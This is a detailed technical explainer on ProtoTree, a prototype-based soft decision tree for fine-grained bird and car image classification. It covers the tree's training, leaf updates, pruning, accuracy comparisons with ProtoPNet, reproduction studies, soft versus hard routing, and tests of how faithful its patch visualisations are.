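ProtoTree's loss has one part, the cross-entropy between the tree's prediction and the true label, whereas HPnet's had four. Gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, changes the network and the prototypes together. For the tanager photograph, it raises the weight of the correct path by moving the chest and wing prototypes closer to the matching patches and the eye-stripe prototype further away. Every class with a leaf below a node influences that node's prototype, so the root's prototype has to suit all 200 species and isn't assigned to any one of them.

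ProtoTree can do without a clustering term because the exponential has the same effect. A node sends a photograph right with a weight of 0.99 only if its prototype lies within 0.01 of one of the photograph's patches. Any node that separates its inputs sharply therefore ends up with a prototype very close to a real patch.

The exponential also produces very small gradients at large distances, which may explain some failures in later experiments. At a distance of 5, the right weight is about 0.007, and a small change in distance barely alters it. If a prototype starts far from every patch, gradient descent therefore moves it very little.

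Nauta and colleagues start from a network pretrained on other photographs. They keep most of its layers fixed for the first 30 epochs, while the prototypes settle, and then train everything together. The pretrained layers still change much more slowly than the prototypes, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) a hundred times smaller for birds. Training lasts 100 epochs for the birds and 500 for the cars. The bird training set includes five versions of each photograph (four corner crops and the whole picture).

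At depth 8, the prototypes and leaves account for 116,480 of ProtoTree's roughly 24.1 million trainable parameters, or half a percent. Whether two patches count as similar depends almost entirely on ResNet50, which the tree diagram does not explain.

### A separate rule for the leaves

Nauta and colleagues tried setting the class probabilities at the leaves by gradient descent, but accuracy was worse. They suggest this may be because it made the optimisation too complex. If the network and prototypes stay fixed, choosing the best leaves is a convex problem, so it has no poor local solutions. They therefore adapted a derivative-free update rule from earlier work on neural decision forests.

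Under this rule, each training photograph gives every leaf some credit for the photograph's true class:

credit = (path probability of leaf × leaf's probability for the true class) / tree's probability for the true class

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all leaves, so the credit for each photograph sums to 1. In the tanager example, the last leaf contributed 0.793 of the tree's 0.795 for the tanager, so it gets 0.998 of the credit. Each leaf adds up its credit over the training set, separately for each class, and these totals become the new inputs to its softmax.

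The original rule for updating the leaves requires an extra pass through the training images in every epoch. ProtoTree instead updates the leaves after each small batch of images, using the predictions already computed for that batch. This roughly halves the training time and keeps the leaves current as the prototypes change.

Most of the finished leaves hold either a single class or an almost uniform distribution over all classes. Nauta and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which compares the prediction with a label that puts all its weight on one class. The update rule also favours these two outcomes. It applies a softmax to each leaf's credit totals, which turns modest differences in credit into large differences in probability. A leaf with 30 units for the tanager and 25 for the cardinal gives the tanager a probability of 0.993. A leaf that has received almost no credit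 has totals near zero for every class, so with 200 species it gives each a probability of about 0.005. Credit also tends to concentrate, since a leaf that already favours tanagers receives a larger share of the credit from the next tanager photograph.

### Pruning

A nearly uniform leaf adds almost the same amount to every class, so it has little effect on which class the tree predicts. Nauta and colleagues delete every leaf whose highest class probability is 0.01 or less, about twice the uniform value. A leaf with credit for only one species passes this threshold with about 0.7 units, less than one photograph's worth, so the deleted leaves have learned almost nothing.

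When pruning removes a leaf, the node above it has only one branch left and no longer separates anything. Pruning deletes that node and its prototype too, and moves the remaining branch up into its place. If every leaf in a subtree is almost uniform, pruning removes the whole subtree. The leaves on the remaining branch gain a little weight, because none now goes to the removed leaves, so pruning can change a prediction. At depth 9, it lowered the bird trees' average accuracy only from 82.206% to 82.192%, a net loss of about one photograph in 7,000.

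On the bird dataset, pruning removed 60.5% of the 511 prototypes and left about 202. On the car dataset, where the trees started at depth 11 with 2,047 prototypes, it removed 90.5% and left about 195.

These figures imply that the pruned bird tree has about 203 leaves for 200 species and the car tree has about 196 leaves for 196 types of car, or roughly one leaf per class. This is because a binary tree with *L* leaves always has *L* − 1 nodes. A tree that consists of a single leaf has no nodes, and each split turns one leaf into a node with two leaves below it, which adds one node and one leaf.

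Nauta and colleagues present having about one leaf per class mainly as a gain in compactness, but it also limits what a tree can represent. A class with one leaf has a single path, so every image of that class has to pass the same sequence of tests. Female Scarlet Tanagers are yellowish and have no red chest, so a path that begins with "red chest present" cannot be right for them. The tree would need a second tanager leaf on the other side of the root, and with about 203 leaves it has room for few such additions. In ProtoPNet, some of a species' ten prototypes can match the male while others match the female.

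### Projection at the end

ProtoTree projects its prototypes once, after pruning, whereas ProtoPNet does so every ten epochs during training. Projection changes ProtoTree almost not at all because its prototypes already lie very close to training patches. The average distance from a prototype to its nearest training patch was 0.0020 for the birds and 0.0005 for the cars. If a prototype moves by 0.0020, its distance to any patch in a new photograph changes by at most 0.0020, and the weight of the right branch changes by at most about 0.2% of its value. Accuracy on the birds was 82.192% before projection and 82.199% after.

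A ProtoTree prototype belongs to no class, so its nearest patch could come from a bird that never reaches that part of the tree. Nauta and colleagues allow only patches from species that are the main class of some leaf below the node, so that people see a picture that resembles the birds that reach the node. This restriction increased the average distance a prototype had to move by only 0.00006 and left accuracy practically unchanged.

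### Accuracy and ensembles

The first ProtoTree row in the table gives the average accuracy of five trained trees, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the birds and 0.2 on the cars. The ensembles average the predictions of several models trained on the same data. Accuracies are percentages.

| Model | Birds: accuracy | Birds: prototypes | Cars: accuracy | Cars: prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
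| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 2,000 | 86.1 | 1,960 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 202 | 86.6 | 195 |
| 3 ProtoPNets | 84.8 | 6,000 | 91.4 | 5,880 |
| 3 ProtoTrees | 86.6 | 605 | 90.3 | 586 |
| 5 ProtoTrees | 87.2 | 1,008 | 91.5 | 977 |

A single ProtoTree was more accurate than ProtoPNet by 3.0 percentage points on the bird dataset and 0.5 points on the car dataset, using about a tenth as many prototypes. It kept nearly all of this accuracy when it followed only one path per image. The claim that ProtoTree ensembles outperform ProtoPNet ensembles holds for the bird dataset, but on the car dataset three ProtoTrees were 1.1 points less accurate than three ProtoPNets, and it took five ProtoTrees to match them.

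On the birds, five trees matched networks without prototypes, which reached between 85.8% and 87.5% at the same image size. On the cars, comparable networks scored about 93.7%, roughly two points higher than five trees. Larger images raise the accuracy of such networks to as much as 90.4% on the birds.

Averaging five trees added about five points of accuracy on both datasets, a large gain for models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the training images. Averaging helps only when models make different mistakes, so the trees must disagree on many photographs, and the sequence of tests each applies to a bird depends partly on chance during training. The ensemble is more accurate than a single tree, but the reader has to reconcile five sequences.

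### Why the comparison with ProtoPNet is uneven

The three-point lead on the birds can't be credited to the tree alone. Nauta and colleagues compare their ResNet50 results with those Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet with ResNet34, a smaller network. The ResNet50 was also pretrained on iNaturalist 2017, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, which is much closer to the task than ImageNet's general photographs. For the cars, Nauta and colleagues used ImageNet. ProtoPNet did have the advantage of being tested on photographs cropped to the bird, while ProtoTree classified whole photographs.

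Changing the network can affect accuracy more than switching from ProtoPNet to ProtoTree. On uncropped bird photographs, *This Looks Better than That* (2024) reports 72.4% accuracy for ProtoPNet with ResNet34 and 81.1% with ResNet50, a difference of 8.7 points, which is nearly three times ProtoTree's lead. In the same table, ProtoTree reaches 82.2% with ResNet50, so its lead shrinks to 1.1 points. Separately trained ProtoTrees vary by about 0.7 points, so a gap that small is weak evidence that either design is better.

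### Later reproductions

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) retrained ProtoTree in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, running the original code with its default settings for 100 epochs. They got 83.1% on the birds, slightly above the published average, and 83.2% on the cars, 3.4 points below the published figure. The most obvious reason for the gap on the cars is that the original training on them lasted five times as long.

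The original code depends on old versions of its supporting software. Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024), in *CaBRNet, An Open-Source Library For Developing And Evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models*, rebuilt ProtoTree and ProtoPNet for current software. Their library can load models trained with the original code. It also has a compatibility mode that reproduces the original calculations operation by operation, which the developers checked with tests of data loading, training, pruning and projection. They published six ProtoTrees for classifying birds, with depths of 9 and 10, so that researchers can study the trees without training their own. The paper gives no accuracy figures for these six trees, so it is evidence that the method can be rebuilt, but not of how well the rebuilt trees classify.

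Moffett, Willard and colleagues ran a harder test in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*. Two of them, Barnett and Rudin, had also worked on ProtoPNet. The team re-implemented five prototype models, including a ProtoTree of depth 9, and automatically searched for good training settings with a limited computing budget. They built two versions of each model, one using the usual distance between vectors and the other using *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

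The paper's appendix (2026) reports that ProtoTree, with ResNet50 and the usual distance, reached 73.6% accuracy on the bird dataset, nearly nine points below the original result. With cosine similarity, it reached 82.5%. ProtoPNet scored higher in both cases.

| Bird photographs | ProtoTree (ResNet50) | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 82.2 | 79.2 (ResNet34, cropped) |
| Xu-Darme and colleagues (2023) | 83.1 | 72.5 (ResNet50, cropped) |
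| Moffett and colleagues, usual distance | 73.6 | 84.5 (ResNet50) |
| Moffett and colleagues, cosine similarity | 82.5 | 86.5 (ResNet50) |

In these experiments, ProtoPNet's accuracy with ResNet50 and the usual distance ranges from 72.5% to 84.5%, and ProtoTree's from 73.6% to 83.1%. The training recipe affects both models more than the choice between them does. ProtoTree can probably do better than 73.6% with the usual distance, because Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues did much better with the original code. Moffett and colleagues also set aside a tenth of the training images to choose settings. They say their results show how easy each model is to tune, not its full potential, and by that standard ProtoTree with the usual distance is hard to tune.

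ProtoTree is also sensitive to the underlying network. The same search gave it 40.5% with DenseNet-161 and 12.4% with VGG-19, two other standard convolutional networks. Cosine similarity raised these to 64.2% and 57.0%, still well below ProtoPNet's 78.6% and 73.4%. The exponential's weak gradients at large distances may partly explain the low initial results, since cosine similarity cannot grow with the length of the vectors. The remaining gap of 14 to 16 points is more likely due to the single path per class. If the network represents parts poorly, each test is less reliable, and one wrong turn is enough to miss the correct leaf.

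The pattern is the same on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds. Using ResNet50, ProtoTree scored 72.8% with the usual distance and 77.1% with cosine similarity, while ProtoPNet scored 83.5% and 84.7%. Moffett and colleagues did not test ProtoTree on Stanford Cars. They report that the original files are no longer available and that the public copy they used for other models has documented labelling errors. ProtoTree's published 86.6% on that dataset is therefore harder to check now.

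ProtoTree's savings in prototypes hold up better than its accuracy. In the cosine versions with ResNet50, counting only distinct patches, ProtoTree used 199 prototypes on the bird dataset and ProtoPNet used 829. That is about a fourfold reduction rather than tenfold, and ProtoTree's accuracy was four points lower.

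## How depth and soft routing affect ProtoTree's explanations

Training a ProtoTree requires choosing its starting depth. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves, which lets the tree separate more classes but can also add a decision to the explanation. Nauta and colleagues trained five trees at every depth from 7 to 11 on both datasets. The table gives the finished trees' average accuracy (%) and the average number of prototypes left after pruning, which removes the leaves that learned almost nothing.

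| Starting depth | Leaves at the start | Birds: accuracy | Birds: prototypes | Cars: accuracy | Cars: prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 41.8 | 127 | 53.8 | 127 |
| 8 | 256 | 81.0 | 200 | 85.0 | 195 |
| 9 | 512 | 82.2 | 202 | 85.6 | 195 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 82.0 | 203 | 86.1 | 196 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 82.4 | 207 | 86.6 | 195 |

### Accuracy at each depth

Accuracy on the birds nearly doubles between depths 7 and 8, mostly because a tree of depth 7 has too few leaves. Each leaf can rank only one species first, so a depth-7 tree that follows a single path can predict at most 128 of the 200 species, which limits its accuracy to about 64%. A soft tree could in principle predict a species that ranks second in several leaves, but this should be rare when most leaves hold a single class. A tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves, enough for every species.

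On the cars, the number of leaves explains nearly all of the shortfall. A depth-7 tree has leaves for 65% of the 196 types. If it classified those types as accurately as the depth-8 tree classifies all of them, it would score 55.5%, and it scored 53.8%. The same calculation for the birds gives 51.9%, ten points more than the trees achieved. Accuracy also varied about four times as much among the five depth-7 bird trees as among those of depth 8. One possible reason is that photographs of the 72 species without a leaf are still used in training, and may make the shared prototypes less useful for classifying the other species. Nauta and colleagues do not investigate this.

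Accuracy improves little beyond depth 8. On the birds, it rises by 1.3 points between depths 8 and 11, and from depth 9 onwards the differences are smaller than the variation among trees of the same depth. On the cars, it rises by only 1.6 points in total, but every extra level adds some. Nauta and colleagues think the cars benefit from each level because different types of car share fewer similar parts, so a less balanced tree suits them better. The root of a balanced tree needs a prototype that about half of the types have, whereas a lopsided tree can split off a few types at a time, using a part that only they have. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

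Starting with a deep tree adds few parameters. At depth 11, the prototypes and leaves of the bird tree account for about 0.9 million of its 25 million parameters. Pruning then reduces the tree to about 200 prototypes, whatever its starting depth. The main lasting effect of a deeper start is that the pruned tree is generally less balanced.

### Path length

With a starting depth of 9, a bird photograph passes through 8.3 decisions on average, and the paths range from 3 to 9. No binary tree could do much better, because separating 200 equally common species takes an average of at least log₂(200), or about 7.6, yes-or-no decisions. The car trees started at depth 11 and average 8.6 decisions, with paths of 4 to 11, although the minimum for cars is also about 7.6.

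The minimum depth grows slowly with the number of classes. A tree for 1,000 classes would need about ten decisions per photograph, roughly two more than the bird tree. But it would need at least 999 prototypes, so checking the whole model would take about five times as long.

The starting depth also limits the longest path. If each node split off a single species, a tree for 200 species would need about 100 decisions for an average photograph. A tree that starts at depth 9 needs at most nine. In an ensemble of five such trees, a reader may have to follow up to 45 decisions, and about 42 on average.

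As with HPnet, a chain of decisions is accurate only if each decision is very reliable. The hard version of the bird tree is about 82% accurate and makes an average of 8.3 decisions per image, so if errors were independent, each decision would have to be right about 97.6% of the time.

### Reducing the soft tree to one path

Nauta and colleagues compared the full soft tree with two ways of predicting from a single path after training. The first computes every path probability and uses the *most probable leaf*. The second is a *greedy walk*, which starts at the root and takes the more probable branch at each node.

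| Method | Birds: accuracy | Birds: fidelity | Cars: accuracy | Cars: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full soft tree | 82.20 | – | 86.58 | – |
| Most probable leaf | 82.19 | 0.999 | 86.58 | 1.000 |
| Greedy walk | 82.07 | 0.987 | 86.43 | 0.992 |

Using only the most probable leaf instead of soft routing changes about one bird label in a thousand and practically no car labels. The greedy walk changes 13 bird labels in a thousand but gives only 1.3 fewer correct answers. Most of those 13 changes therefore either replace one wrong label with another or are corrections and new errors that cancel out. Nauta and colleagues conclude that a ProtoTree can safely be converted to a hard tree and that one path can explain each prediction.

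To find the most probable leaf, the model generally has to compare the photograph with all of its roughly 200 prototypes, because each leaf's weight depends on the nodes above it. The label comes from the chosen path, but nodes elsewhere in the tree affect which path the model chooses. The greedy walk uses only the eight or so prototypes on its own path. If the greedy tree makes the predictions as well as explaining them, its path therefore shows every branching decision behind the label, but accuracy drops by 0.13 points on the birds and 0.15 on the cars.

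### When one path gives a different answer

A greedy walk can miss the most probable leaf because it chooses each branch without considering the nodes below it. Suppose the root of a small tree tests for a white chest. If the chest is white, the next node tests for a blue-grey wing, and if not, it tests for a long, thin bill. In a photograph of a hummingbird with a pale underside, the nearest patches lie 0.60 from the chest prototype, 0.55 from the wing prototype and 0.05 from the bill prototype, so the weights on the "present" branches are 0.549, 0.577 and 0.951.

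| Leaf | Branch weights | Path probability |
|---|---|---|
| White chest, blue-grey wing: nuthatch | 0.549 × 0.577 | 0.317 |
| White chest, no blue-grey wing: gull | 0.549 × 0.423 | 0.232 |
| No white chest, long bill: hummingbird | 0.451 × 0.951 | 0.429 |
| No white chest, no long bill: catbird | 0.451 × 0.049 | 0.022 |

At the root, the greedy path goes towards "white chest" by a small margin. It ends at the nuthatch leaf without reaching the bill, the clearest evidence in the picture. The most probable leaf is the hummingbird, and if each leaf holds a single species, the full tree also predicts a hummingbird.

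This kind of error can happen only when no leaf holds more than half of the weight. A path probability is a product of branch weights, none above 1, so it cannot be larger than any one of them. If a leaf holds more than half of the weight, every branch on the way to it must also weigh more than half, so the greedy walk ends there.

On the birds, ProtoTree's greedy walk disagreed with the full tree on 1.3% of photographs and the most probable leaf disagreed on 0.1%, so the two gave different labels for at least 1.2%. By the rule above, no leaf held more than half of the weight in those photographs. For the cars, the figure is at least 0.8%. The true shares of photographs without such a leaf could be much larger, since the greedy walk often finds the most probable leaf even when that leaf holds little weight.

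The most probable leaf can also predict a different class from the full tree if several less probable leaves favour the same class. For example, a tree might have one leaf for red male Scarlet Tanagers and another for yellowish females. Given a photograph of a moulting male, partly red and partly yellowish, the root gives "red chest" a weight of 0.75, and the next node gives "black wing" a weight of 0.47 because the wing is in shadow. The leaf for red males gets 0.75 × 0.47 = 0.35, the cardinal leaf beside it gets 0.75 × 0.53 = 0.40, and the leaf for females gets the remaining 0.25. The cardinal leaf is the most probable, and the greedy walk also ends there, but the full tree correctly predicts the tanager with a probability of 0.60.

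This second kind of disagreement is unlikely in ProtoTrees. After pruning, they have roughly one leaf per class, and most leaves assign nearly all their probability to one class. A class's total probability is then almost equal to the weight of its only leaf, so the tree usually predicts the class of the heaviest leaf.

### How much weight the displayed path carries

The same property makes a fidelity of 0.999 much less informative than it looks. Suppose a tree has exactly one pure leaf for each of the 200 species, and a blurred photograph gives the top leaf a weight of 0.03 and every other leaf about 0.005. The most probable leaf still gives the same label as the full tree. Fidelity measures only whether these labels match, so it would be perfect even if every photograph were like this one.

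The weight on a path can shrink quickly even when each decision looks clear. The table shows the remaining weight when every branch on the path has the same weight.

| Weight of each branch | 3 decisions | 8 decisions | 11 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

If a path has eight branches, each taken with probability 0.9, its leaf receives 0.43 of the weight. The other 0.57 splits off at eight different nodes, and the largest share, 0.10, does so at the root. If every leaf represents a different species, no other species can receive more than 0.10, so the path's species is still predicted even though most of the weight goes to other leaves.

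For a path of eight decisions to carry 0.9 of the weight, its branches have to average about 0.987. This is hard to achieve under ProtoTree's formula, where a "present" branch reaches 0.987 only if some patch lies within about 0.013 of the prototype, and an "absent" branch only if every patch is at least 4.3 away. Training encourages these extreme distances because the loss falls as the correct leaf's weight approaches 1, but new photographs may not match the prototypes as closely.

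Nauta and colleagues publish accuracy, fidelity and path length, but not the distribution of path weights, so it is unclear from their results how much weight the displayed path usually carries. A researcher could easily measure this by running CaBRNet's ready-trained bird trees and recording the largest path probability for each test photograph. A histogram of the tree's confidence would be nearly as good, because when a species has one nearly pure leaf, the probability the tree assigns to that species nearly equals the weight of the path to that leaf. For example, if a tanager species has such a leaf and the tree assigns it a probability of 95%, about 95% of the weight must have reached that leaf.

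In a ProtoTree with one leaf per class, nearly all the support for the predicted class comes from the displayed path, even when that path has a low weight. The remaining weight supports other classes. In the invented cardinal tree, by contrast, more than half of the winner's total could come from other leaves. So if the tanager path has a weight of 0.43, it still shows why the tanager got its score, but not how close the runner-up's score was. Showing the path's weight and the runner-up's path as well would provide most of that missing information.

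### Soft trees in other fields

Soft trees without prototypes do not always have leaves with this simple structure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QDSP*, studied 51 infants with very low birth weight, of whom 37 later died and 14 developed cerebral palsy. Their model uses 53 clinical variables recorded up to hospital discharge to predict which of the two outcomes occurred. It has four soft trees of depth 3, each using a different selection of the variables. For each tree, a small neural network combines the weights of the eight leaves with the tree's input variables.

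Wang and colleagues trace one patient through a tree. The model gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.9997, but the most probable leaf held only 0.170 of the weight, compared with 0.125 per leaf if the weight were spread evenly over eight leaves. Three branch probabilities of about 0.55 multiply to roughly 0.170, so the highlighted path is equivalent to three nearly even decisions. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the path as a dominant tendency, not a deterministic route.

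They also added 0.1 to the weight of each leaf and measured how much the output changed. Some leaves with little weight had more influence than leaves with a lot, so in this model even the path probabilities are a poor guide to which leaves mattered. Part of the prediction may not depend on the trees. A version with the same variable selection and a neural network but no trees was 90% accurate, against 92% for the full model, a difference of about one infant, although the full model ranked the infants better by risk. This example shows that a model can be almost certain of its answer when the path it displays has very little weight, but one patient, chosen by the researchers as representative, is not enough to tell how often the weight is spread this thinly.

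A ProtoTree averages its leaves' probabilities and does nothing further with them, so to give a class a probability of 99.97%, it has to send nearly all of the weight to leaves for that class. Some other soft trees, including the one in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026), average the leaves' raw scores and then apply the softmax. Suppose one leaf holds 0.6 of the weight and scores two classes 10 and 0, and another holds 0.4 and scores them 0 and 2. Averaging the scores gives 6 and 0.8, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.994 for the first class. Averaging the probabilities, as ProtoTree does, gives 0.65. In a tree like Yang's, a user therefore can't infer a path's weight from the model's confidence.

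Yang instead judges interpretability by how many input variables each node relies on. A training penalty cut the effective number per node from 8.94 to 1.54 on a small dataset of wines, and from 45.28 to 9.06 on images of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell from 100.0% to 93.9% on the wines, a difference of about two test samples, and rose from 92.3% to 94.6% on the digits. Simpler nodes are easier to read, but the penalty does not act on the routing, so a tree with one variable at every node could still spread its weight over many paths. ProtoTree could do so too, although it already has only one prototype at each node.

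Researchers disagree about whether spreading the weight over several paths makes a tree harder to understand. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, argues that it does, because the reader has to consider all those paths at once. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) argues that its soft regression forest, which predicts numbers by combining several soft trees, is still easy to trace because a few high-probability routes typically dominate the decision. Both views can be right about different models, since steep branch functions concentrate the weight and gentle ones spread it. Whether a few routes dominate therefore needs checking for each trained model. Even when they do, there are more routes to follow than the single path that ProtoTree's users see.

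Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference*, rate soft trees as highly as hard trees for explainability. They built a chip that uses a soft tree to warn people with diabetes of low blood sugar. They rate random forests lower because a forest's output combines many trees instead of coming from a single line of reasoning. But they also describe soft prediction as a weighted combination of many paths, so by their own standard soft trees should rate lower than hard trees too, unless one path has most of the weight.

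A tree of depth 12 can have up to 4,096 leaves, so their chip sends many random walks through the deeper levels instead of calculating every path. At each node, a walk picks a branch with a probability equal to the branch's weight, so the share of walks that end at a leaf estimates that leaf's path probability. If a ProtoTree's displayed path had a weight of 0.43, about 57 out of 100 such walks would end at other leaves. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, it takes 738 walks to get within 0.05 of the exact output with 95% confidence, so a single walk is a poor estimate of the whole tree's output.

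### What hard routing costs

Soft routing handles uncertainty at intermediate nodes better because it predicts over all paths, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025). Cheng and colleagues point out that a hard tree is very sensitive to noise, because a small error in a sensor reading can push the reading across a threshold. Soft routing can also improve accuracy. Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, compared trees of depth 3 on seven clinical datasets by area under the curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Soft trees averaged 0.87 and hard trees 0.83, although logistic regression, which has no tree, reached 0.88.

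Making a soft tree hard after training can reduce performance far more than it did for ProtoTree. Marton trained soft trees to control simulated devices, then converted them to hard trees and tested both. The table gives the average reward over 25 trials (higher is better) for both versions, a tree trained as a hard tree from the start, and an ordinary neural network.

| Task | Soft tree | Same tree made hard | Tree trained hard | Neural network |
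|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |
| Mountain Car | −4 | −10 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −191 |

In CartPole, the model has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, and the highest possible score is 500. The soft tree scored 500, and its hard version lost almost three quarters of that. The conversion probably also reduced each node to a single input variable, as in an ordinary decision tree, so hard routing may not account for the whole loss. Errors also matter more in control tasks than in classification. The tree makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and a few wrong ones can make the pole fall, whereas mislabeling one bird does not affect the next photograph. ProtoTree's small loss is therefore good evidence that ProtoTree can be converted safely, but it does not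 show that soft trees in general can be.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) calls this kind of conversion *freezing* and applies it to soft trees that plan bridge maintenance. The frozen tree keeps the depth and all the nodes of the soft one, so it can still be too large to read. The paper identifies the exponential growth of nodes with depth as an obstacle to interpretability. In ProtoTree, pruning largely solves this problem.

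### Training hard trees directly

Marton's alternative avoids conversion. Each node rounds its branch weight to 0 or 1 during prediction, so the model is a hard tree throughout training. Hard routing normally provides no gradient for training, so Marton uses a *straight-through operator*, which ignores the rounding when calculating parameter updates and uses the slope of the underlying smooth function. People use the trained tree unchanged, so the displayed path matches the calculation exactly.

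In the table above, the directly trained hard trees came close to the soft trees on CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum, and did far better on Mountain Car. But they fell well short of the neural network on Lunar Lander.

Marton also tested the method on tabular data against CART, the standard algorithm that builds a hard tree one split at a time. With default settings, the new method's average macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 averaged over the classes, was 0.764 on 22 datasets with two classes, against 0.747 for CART. On 14 datasets with more than two classes, it averaged 0.638, against 0.738 for CART. Training a prototype tree this way may therefore work poorly on the bird task, which has 200 classes, but this is only indirect evidence because the experiments used ordinary variables, not image patches.

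*Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026) trains its trees as ordinary hard trees and uses soft routing only for borderline cases. Each node has a threshold with an uncertainty zone around it. For example, if a node splits at a blood pressure of 150 and its zone extends 5 units either way, a reading of 160 goes right and a reading of 140 goes left, each with its full weight. A reading of 148 falls inside the zone, so the node sends 0.7 of the weight left and 0.3 right, and the tree flags the prediction as uncertain. An unflagged prediction therefore comes from a single path.

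The paper also tested a variant that splits the weight at a borderline node but uses hard routing below it. On 72 datasets, the two versions gave the same results to four decimal places, which suggests that few inputs reach a second borderline node that affects the result. A ProtoTree could similarly split the weight only when the distance is close to 0.69, where its two branches have equal weight. It would then follow one path for clear photographs and show two or more only when a part is neither clearly present nor clearly absent.

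## What the pictures at ProtoTree's nodes show

A hard ProtoTree can show the exact path that led to a label and still mislead people, because they interpret the path by looking at pictures. At each node, they see a crop of the training photograph that supplied the prototype next to a crop of the new photograph. But the tree compares vectors, so the quality of the explanation depends on how well each crop represents its vector.

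### From a vector to a rectangle

Nauta and colleagues make a node's picture from the training photograph that supplied its prototype at projection. They pass that photograph through the network again and record how similar each patch is to the prototype. This gives a 7 by 7 grid, the *similarity map*, in which the prototype's own patch scores exactly 1. They enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels with bicubic upsampling, which fits smooth curves between neighbouring values. They then cut a rectangle from the photograph at the location of the best match, and this is the node's picture. They crop new photographs in the same way.

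As Xu-Darme and colleagues point out, ProtoTree sets the other 48 cells to zero before upsampling. The position of the rectangle's edges therefore depends only on which cell best matches the prototype. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the photograph.

Nauta and colleagues call the displayed tree a faithful explanation because it routes with the same vector that the picture represents. The tree does route with that vector, but each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring values, so after many layers the vector for one cell may depend on the whole photograph. Upsampling assumes, for example, that the top-left cell describes the top-left corner, and nothing in ProtoTree's training enforces that.

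### Blacking out the evidence

If the rectangle marks the region that produced a match, blacking out that region should destroy the match. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested this on the ProtoTrees they had retrained. They ranked the pixels of a photograph by importance, blacked out the top 0.1%, and continued in steps of 0.1% up to 2%. At each step they recomputed the similarity at the same cell and divided it by the original value. The closer the average ratio is to 0, the more the match depended on the deleted pixels.

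They compared ProtoTree's own upsampling with three other ways to rank the pixels. *SmoothGrads* estimates how strongly each pixel affects the similarity, averaged over ten noisy copies of the photograph. *PRP* (prototype relevance propagation) distributes the similarity score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. The third ranking was random.

| Ranking | Birds: prototypes | Birds: new photographs | Cars: prototypes | Cars: new photographs |
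|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ProtoTree's upsampling | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| SmoothGrads | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| PRP | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

ProtoTree's pictures did barely better than random ones. Suppose a node sends a bird right with a weight of 0.90. If blacking out most of the supposed evidence multiplies that weight by 0.95, it falls only to 0.86, and the bird still goes right.

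The pixels PRP found were more important, but its ratios are not low either, because removing 2% of the photograph is too little to eliminate the match for many ProtoTree prototypes. With PRP's ranking, the average similarity fell below a fifth of its original value only after about 7% of the photograph was removed, an area of more than three cells. The prototypes also lost their matches at widely different points, which suggests that they respond to regions of different sizes, so a crop of fixed size can't be right for all of them.

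With the same network, ProtoPNet's prototypes reached that mark below 2%. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes cover larger regions because all the classes share them. The models' different similarity formulas could also explain part of the gap. If ε is 0.0001, ProtoPNet's score falls to a fifth of its maximum at a squared distance of about 0.19, whereas ProtoTree's exponential, in the squared form that Xu-Darme and colleagues give, does so at 1.6. This difference does not affect the comparison among rankings within ProtoTree.

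### Background that may not be background

The bird dataset includes an outline of the bird in every photograph, which allowed a second test. Xu-Darme and colleagues took the 2% most important pixels under each ranking and counted a picture as irrelevant if fewer than 5% of those pixels fell on the bird.

| Ranking | Irrelevant prototypes | Irrelevant crops from new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree's upsampling | 35.4% | 51.9% |
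| SmoothGrads | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| PRP | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In ProtoTree's own pictures, about half of the matches in new photographs seem unrelated to the bird. With PRP, only one prototype looks irrelevant. In one example, the displayed crops suggest that ProtoTree is comparing two branches, but PRP and SmoothGrads show that the bird also contributes.

The 5% threshold is low, however. A picture covers about 1,000 pixels, or 2% of the photograph, so it passes if about 50 of them lie on the bird. The 0.5% therefore means that nearly all matches use some of the bird, but a match could still rely mostly on the branch.

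This makes it hard to interpret the background prototypes that Nauta and colleagues report. In one of their trees, a green leaf separates the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern, because terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. In another example, the path for a White-breasted Nuthatch includes a match with "sky background". Nauta and colleagues present these cases as biases that the tree reveals and suggest that a person could replace such a prototype with a better patch.

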